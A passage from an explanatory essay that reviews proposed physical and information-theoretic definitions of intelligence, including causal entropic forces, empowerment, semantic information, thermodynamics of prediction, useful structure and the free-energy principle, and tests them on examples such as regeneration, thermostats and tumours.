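None of the systems had a programmed goal such as "balance the pole". The interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and *τ* was long enough. For the pole, *τ* had to exceed the time it takes to swing through half a circle. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reports a much wider conjecture by Wissner-Gross, that intelligent behaviour in general emerges from an agent's effort to secure its future freedom of action.

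*The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) proposes a theory based on minimising entropy but claims to reach a similar result. The two theories needn't contradict each other if they refer to different entropies. An agent can reduce its uncertainty about the world to gain more choice about what happens next. But "maximise entropy" and "minimise entropy" then explain little about intelligence until someone specifies whose uncertainty is meant and what it is about.

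### Whether the force exists in the simulations

Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that in the simplest simulations the force should be zero. If random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. The total then doesn't depend on the starting point, so there is no gradient.

The corridor shows why, because its pull towards the middle came entirely from the rule that made the ends less random. If a walker that would have hit the wall stays where it is instead, every cell offers two equally likely results at each step. Every starting point then has four equally likely two-step paths, so the path entropy is 2 bits everywhere.

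Walls that absorb particles could also create a gradient, but Kappen notes that the collisions in the simulations were elastic, so the particles bounced off without losing energy. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite. A comparison between two sets of dynamics can replace it, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify the second set. Kappen allows that the tool and cooperation puzzles might escape his objection if part of the system was hidden from the calculation, but he doesn't extend this to the particle or the pole.

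Canessa (2013) claims in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that he published the main relations a decade earlier in a simpler model. He calls it "only partially true" that the adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths.

### Make-believe physics and closed doors

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the theory's physics "make-believe" in a New Yorker article, because real carts don't balance poles by themselves and a real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box.

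In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), the science writer Philip Ball answers that physicists have long explored what would happen under invented rules, and that this helps them identify a phenomenon's essential features. He had at first defended the paper, but after seeing a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company Entropica, he found its claims about trading stocks and commanding ships over the top. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) avoids the complaint about invented forces by treating the principle as a statement about what we know of a system's future. If a group knows that one of two doors leads to more options but doesn't know which, the model predicts how its members will divide between them.

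The rule also assumes foresight. Calculating the force now requires knowing how likely each path is up to time *τ*, and so how the world will respond. A real cart has no such knowledge. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from "learned models of their world". Ball (2013) also reports their idea that natural selection might favour agents that keep more possible futures open in this way. These are reasonable accounts of how an animal or a robot could use the principle, but the formula doesn't explain how to learn a good enough model of the world, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

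Marcus and Davis also complain that the examples are hand-picked. In the tool puzzle, the large disc had the most options once it could touch the disc in the tube, so the set-up determined what the "goal" would be. They add that apes take grapes over cucumbers instead of keeping the choice open forever, and that people who marry give up options on purpose without being irrational. They answer the possible objection that marriage opens other options by saying that the theory then needs a new account of what counts as an option in every case.

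A chess player who only wanted more possible futures would avoid giving checkmate, because it ends the game. Yet for most of the game, good players do try to keep their own choices open and restrict their opponent's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains this by treating options as a means. An agent that wants to maximise some utility will usually try to increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors, because that makes it more able to get what it wants. It can still give up an option when doing so serves its goal.

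### Empowerment

A related measure, empowerment, counts only the futures that an agent can choose between. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's next few actions can carry to its own later observations:

empowerment = the maximum of I(*A*; *O*) over all ways of choosing actions,

where *A* is the sequence of actions, *O* is what the agent observes afterwards, and I is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

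Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can see where it is and can either stay put or move one tile in any of four directions. In the open, its next action can lead to five different observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three possible observations and reduces its empowerment to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

Empowerment differs from causal path entropy in how it treats noise. If a storm throws the robot onto a random tile whatever the robot does, the robot has many possible futures but no empowerment. Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that the causal entropic force vanishes in a world without randomness. The robot on the quiet floor, however, keeps its 2.32 bits of empowerment in such a world. Empowerment is therefore the better measure of freedom of action.

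Empowerment doesn't measure intelligence, though, because it takes the maximum over all ways of acting. It therefore depends on the agent's body, senses and position, not on how well the agent chooses. An excellent controller and a broken one have equal empowerment if they are in the same robot in the same position. Seeking high empowerment takes some skill, since the agent has to predict what its actions will do, but this goal doesn't determine when the agent should give up a choice for something worth having.

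### Information outside the genes

Another proposal, from the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf in Scientific American's *The Information of Intelligence*, is to compare the lasting information a species stores outside its genes with the information inside them. Shakespeare's plays contain 835,997 words in an order that no gene specified, and they have lasted for centuries. A termite mound can last for tens of millions of years as rock, but Scharf doesn't think it holds the same kind of information.

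People look extreme by his figures. He puts the world's population at 7.5 billion, with 3.2 billion base pairs of DNA each. At two bits per pair, storing everyone's genome separately would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes. He cites an estimate that devices produce 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes of data a day, so they would match that total in under two and a half days. This overstates the information in the DNA, since people's genomes are almost identical and would compress well. But much of the devices' output doesn't last.

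The ratio may be useful for Scharf's other purpose, looking for signs of minds elsewhere in the universe. An alien structure might be only a larger termite mound, or its information content might suggest that something designed it. The ratio is an awkward measure of intelligence, because it has risen enormously since people invented writing, printing and computers, while their brains have changed little. Even a security camera recording an empty car park all night raises it. Scharf doesn't claim to have found the best measure for comparing species.

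## Intelligence as organisation that serves an end

Definitions based on order or information can give useless material as much weight as useful material. For example, a recording of an empty car park can take up as much space as a recording of a burglary, but only the second is useful to the police. A common fix is to count only the order or information that does something for the system that has it, but it is hard to define "does something" without making the definition circular.

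### Information that fits a purpose

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay on the speed of technological change, defines order as a measure of how well information fits a purpose. In evolution, that purpose is survival. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* adds the example of a program that simulates evolution to find good investments, where the purpose is to make money.

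Kurzweil's definition deals with several awkward cases. Noise is unpredictable but fits no purpose. The sequence 0101010… looks orderly, but its digits add nothing new after the first couple. A recording of radiation from space contains information, but doubling its length adds data without any deeper order.

Kurzweil also separates order from complexity. A scientific theory that unites several older ones may be simpler than they were and still fit its purpose better. He thinks that in evolution, greater order has usually, but not always, brought greater complexity.

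He doesn't provide a way to measure the fit. Measuring it requires someone to define the problem first, which Kurzweil regards as the key to any evolutionary algorithm. An investor can define the problem for the stock-market program, but nobody defined one for bacteria, so an exact version of the definition needs another way to identify their purpose.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for a system's purpose in its own survival. They start with the mutual information between the system and its surroundings, the measure that empowerment uses for actions and observations. Semantic information is the part of this mutual information that the system needs to keep existing.

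Their test is to scramble the information a system has about its surroundings and see how well the system survives. Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If someone moved these birds to random places in the forest, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die within a year. Rocks swapped between fields would last as long as before, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea would be in much the same condition an hour later. The birds' information about their surroundings therefore has a high value for survival, while any information a rock or a hurricane carries about its location has very little.

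To make this exact, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a number for how well a system is surviving. They use its negative entropy, so the value of the information is

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual),

where S is the entropy of the system's state after a chosen time. The reason for using entropy is that only a minute share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would give a living bacterium. If its state is very uncertain, it is unlikely to be in one of those arrangements. The reverse doesn't hold, since a system can have low entropy and be dead. But a crystal gets no credit for its order here, because scrambling its relation to its surroundings makes no difference to it.

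In the worked example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It walks towards the food and eats as soon as it is at most one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it almost certainly dies, and the model represents death as a state of high entropy.

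Food in any of the three middle places is already within reach, so the agent only has to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the amount of semantic information is their entropy, 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival, but scrambling everything it knows raises the entropy of its state after five steps by 22.1 bits.

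The value of information can be far out of proportion to its amount. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places, and an agent with time to visit only one. Learning which place has the hamburger takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that one bit of information, the agent misses the hamburger half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average.

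The amount of semantic information can't measure intelligence, because it also includes information that does harm. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it uses information about its surroundings, but the value of that information is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that their measure could define autonomous agency, and that anything alive must have a lot of semantic information, but they don't present the measure as a definition of intelligence.

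### The cost of useless memory

There is also a physical reason to leave useless information out. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system that responds to a fluctuating signal, such as a molecule in a cell whose surroundings keep changing. Its state carries some information about the signal's present value (memory) and some about its next value (prediction). Each time the signal changes, the work that goes to waste is on average

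*W* = *kT* ln 2 × (memory − prediction),

with both quantities in bits. They call the difference "useless nostalgia".

Suppose the signal has two equally likely values and a 10% chance of switching between them at each step. A molecule whose shape almost always matches the present value has about 1 bit of memory. The present value leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next one, so the memory holds about 0.53 bits of information about the next value, and the molecule wastes about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at room temperature. If a coin toss decided each value, the memory would hold no information about the next one, and the molecule would waste about twice as much energy.

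The formula is exact for the steps in which the signal changes. The system can also waste energy as it settles after each change, so over a whole run the total nostalgia is only a lower limit on the wasted energy.

*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) infers that any sufficiently efficient system has to encode a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. This is true only if the system has to remember something. A system with no memory has no nostalgia, so a rock that does not respond to the signal avoids this kind of waste completely. Still and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems with some memory.

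The result also doesn't distinguish useful predictions from useless ones. A molecule that tracks a regular but harmless vibration may predict it perfectly and waste almost nothing. Because Still and colleagues assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, their formula doesn't cover systems that use predictions to change their surroundings.

### Djordjevic's useful structure

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) tries to combine usefulness, behaviour and energy. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure" in ways that improve prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Djordjevic, its only author, founded a company that develops AI infrastructure tools, but he says the company had no part in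 the work.

Djordjevic uses three separate quantities because a system can be capable but wasteful, or efficient but narrow.

- Adaptive reach, *A*, is the system's average probability of success over a chosen distribution of environments. Success can mean staying alive or achieving some other goal.
- Useful structure, *C*ᵤ, is the information that the system's internal state carries about the features of the world that will matter for success. The formula is I(*M*; *Z* | *H*), where *M* is the internal state, *Z* the relevant future features, and *H* the raw record of what the system has sensed and done so far. The bar means that information already in *H* doesn't count.
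- Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the work wasted while learning.

A fully trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero. For Djordjevic, it could still count as intelligent, because it may have plenty of useful structure and a wide reach. This improves on measures that reduce intelligence to a single energy ratio.

His example has three learners, each trained for eight rounds. In each round, two coin tosses produce two binary digits. The first determines which of two actions is right, and the second is irrelevant. One learner stores only the relevant digit, another memorises all four combinations with their answers, and the third stores only the irrelevant digit.

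Djordjevic assumes that the table learner has to erase three bits per round and the other learners two, and that erasing each bit takes *kT* ln 2 of work. The efficiencies are in bits gained per *kT* ln 2 of wasted work.

| Learner | Stored | Useful structure | Wasted work | Efficiency | Adaptive reach | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 bit | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 100% |
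| Full table | 2 bits | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Noise | 1 bit | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0.00 | 50% |

To estimate adaptive reach, Djordjevic used 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant digits, and required at least 80% accuracy to pass. The table learner probably does worse because its table has no entries for the new combinations. The noise learner is right half the time by luck, so it doesn't pass in any environment.

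The example shows why the amount of stored information is a poor measure of intelligence, since the table learner stores the most and the noise learner stores as much as the rule learner. Useful structure doesn't distinguish the rule learner from the table learner, because both have the one bit that matters. Adaptive reach, which measures success across environments much as Legg and Hutter's measure does, separates all three learners on its own. The difference in efficiency between the rule learner and the table learner depends entirely on the assumed number of erasures.

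The formula for useful structure also misses the value of reasoning. Suppose a navigator calculates from a logbook where a ship will be tomorrow. The rules of navigation are the same on every voyage, so the answer follows from the log, which is part of *H*. The calculation therefore adds zero bits of useful structure, however difficult it was, because mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to draw a conclusion. A measure that limits the observer's computing time, as epiplexity does, might assign the calculation some value.

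Djordjevic proposes a test. Within one family of tasks and one kind of hardware, useful structure should be a better predictor than size or energy use of how well systems adapt to new situations. If size predicts adaptation better, that would count against the proposal. The test requires an estimate of *C*ᵤ for real systems, and Djordjevic admits that nobody has a general method for making one. Someone must also choose what counts as success, because, as Djordjevic acknowledges, physics alone doesn't supply that criterion.

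### The same end by different means

Biologists often identify a system's end from how it responds when something goes wrong. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, begin with a saying they attribute to the psychologist William James, "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." They define intelligence as competence in navigating a space, which can be any collection of states with some notion of distance between them, such as the possible shapes of a body or patterns of gene activity.

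Regeneration is the main example. If a salamander loses a limb, its cells rebuild the missing part, wherever the cut was, and stop when the limb is complete. When experimenters rearrange a tadpole's face, the eyes and jaws move along unusual paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and the tadpole still becomes a largely normal frog. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frog's face would be scrambled too.

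Newts can even change the mechanism that forms a kidney tubule. Several cells normally join to make the tubule's wall. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them take part, and the tubule stays the same width. When the cells are very large, a single cell bends round on itself to make the same tube, which uses different molecular machinery from coordinating several cells.

Planarian flatworms are more puzzling. Their heads quickly degenerate in a barium solution, because barium blocks channels that their nerve cells need. The tails, still in the solution, then grow new heads that tolerate it. Only a handful of genes differ in activity between the old and new heads. Worms don't meet barium in the wild, so they can't have evolved a specific response to it, and their cells don't multiply fast enough to find one by random variation and selection. Fields and Levin suggest that the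 cells may treat barium as an instance of some more familiar stress, but nobody knows how the worms do it.

These cases fit Flint's definition of an optimising system, which reaches a small set of targets from many starting points and recovers from disturbances. James adds that the means should vary. A ball reaches the bottom of a bowl from any side, but always by rolling downhill, and it stops at the first hollow. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes a harder test, in which a dog must first move further from its goal to get round a fence that blocks the way.

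Regeneration also shows that the end need not be in the genes. Researchers have altered the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells and permanently changed the number of heads the worm regrows, without changing its DNA. An engineer might call this resetting the target, but Fields and Levin treat any statement about a system's goals as an observer's hypothesis, which is good if it helps people predict and control what the system does. Someone who sees no intelligence in a liver may just not have found the right hypothesis.

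### The free-energy principle

Fields and Levin base their account on the free-energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain. The principle describes a living thing as having a model of how its observations arise, and as acting and adjusting its beliefs to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. For a particular observation *o*,

free energy = −log₂ *p*(*o*) + the gap between present beliefs and the best beliefs given *o*.

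The first term measures how surprising the observation is under the model, and the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This free energy measures uncertainty and is different from the energy a cell gets from food.

Suppose an animal's model gives a 50% chance that food is nearby. It also gives an 80% chance of a certain smell if food is there and a 20% chance if it isn't. The animal notices the smell, which had a probability of 1/2 and so carries 1 bit of surprise. It should now be 80% confident that food is nearby. If it stays at 50%, the gap adds 0.32 bits and the free energy is 1.32 bits. Updating its belief brings the free energy down to 1 bit. To reduce the surprise as well, it has to act so that it later observes things its model makes likely.

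A creature that only wanted to avoid surprise might seem best off lying still in a dark room. A defender can answer that an animal's model gives regular meals a high probability, so a hungry animal in a dark room is very surprised in this sense. This answer works, but it builds the animal's ends into the model as probable outcomes. If the model gave starvation a high probability, starving would be unsurprising.

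A broader objection is that the free energy principle applies to nearly anything that persists. Fields and Levin themselves report that it covers every physical system stable enough to be identified over time, and that researchers have used it to model the global climate. If rocks and climates also minimise free energy, minimising it can't be what makes an animal intelligent.

Fields and Levin regard this universality as a strength because it allows one description of behaviour for molecules, cells, animals and ecosystems. On their account, systems differ in how competently they navigate. Other supporters add the condition that intelligent behaviour depends on internal models that guide action. Djordjevic cites work by Pezzulo, Parr and Friston for this view.

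Both replies seem reasonable, but they rely on competence or the added condition to distinguish a rat from a rock. The laws of motion also apply to rats and rocks, and nobody uses them to define intelligence. A measure can apply to everything and still be informative if its values differ from one thing to another. For example, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value of information is defined for a rock but is close to zero.

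### Has organisation replaced optimisation?

All these accounts use some standard of success. Kurzweil calls it a purpose, and Djordjevic calls it a viability or goal criterion. In Fields and Levin's examples, it is the correct limb or face. Adamatzky and Mougkogiannis (2026) need a standard even for very simple matter. In *Mathematical formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks*, they study tiny spheres of heated amino acids that produce electrical spikes. They note that such a material can oscillate strongly while carrying little information about its surroundings, so activity alone isn't enough for intelligence. They measure intelligence relative to a chosen set of stimuli and tasks.

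A standard of success ranks outcomes as better or worse, so it is a preference ordering, which optimisation power also needs. If an account of intelligence as organisation needs this ranking to distinguish useful order from useless order, it hasn't replaced optimisation.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert come closest to avoiding a goal assigned by an outsider. They criticise definitions that rely on one, and they want meaning to depend on the system's own dynamics. But they accept that in their framework the scientist chooses how to measure survival. They defend the choice by arguing that it applies to any physical system, that a system almost always has to exist to achieve anything else, and that it may be possible to derive the measure from the dynamics.

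The second reason shows that survival is useful for most ends, but not that it is the only end. A honeybee that detects an intruder may sting it and die. Scrambling the bee's information about intruders would help it live longer, so the information has negative value when measured by the bee's own survival, although the hive benefits. Playing well doesn't make a chess program more likely to survive, unless its owner deletes programs that lose. Restricting ends to survival therefore leaves out many things people call intelligent.

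Still, the account of organisation offers a useful test, which is to scramble the information a system has and see how much worse its results get. The test would work with any end in place of survival. Optimisation power credits a foolish king with what his army achieves, whereas scrambling tests whether success depends on what the system knows. A bottle cap fails the test because it keeps water in without knowing anything about the water. A lookup table passes because its answers depend on the question, so something else is needed to tell it from an expert.

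### A thermostat, a bacterium and a tumour

Suppose a room is too cold half the time, and a thermostat's switch is on exactly then. The switch carries one bit of information about the room. That bit is useful if the end is a steady temperature, because scrambling it would run the heater at random. It is almost worthless if the end is the thermostat's own survival, because the device would last about as long with the bit scrambled.

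Counting the room and the heater as part of the system changes the answer, because scrambling the switch would then make the system's own temperature less certain. An artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and delivers insulin, raises the same issue. The information it collects hardly affects how long the device lasts, but the person's life may depend on that information. Fields and Levin describe such devices as simple robots that navigate the space of body chemistry. A thermostat does the same with temperature, but the heater is its only means of control, so it has no alternative if the heater breaks.

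A bacterium's organisation can serve an end without anyone assigning it a goal. Many bacteria sense whether the concentration of food is rising as they swim, and use this to move towards it. Scrambling the signal would make them less likely to find food and survive. This is clear evidence of such organisation, but not of much intelligence, since a bacterium has few ways of finding food. A measure such as adaptive reach could still rank it above a person if the chosen environments were hot springs, mud and the insides of animals.

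A tumour is a harder case because it is unclear whose end to use. Its cells respond to shortages of oxygen by attracting new blood vessels, and they can evade the immune system. Scrambling the signals they respond to would probably make the tumour less likely to survive the next few months, so the information in those signals is useful to it. The same information has negative value for the patient. Over several years it may be bad for the tumour as well, because the tumour dies if it kills the patient.

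*Bioelectric networks* describes living things as nested systems in which cells, tissues, organs and whole organisms each solve problems. On that view, the tumour and the patient are both legitimate choices of system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundaries and time period that give the highest value of information. This might pick out the tumour over some months and the patient over a lifetime, but a doctor doesn't need the calculation to decide which of them to treat.
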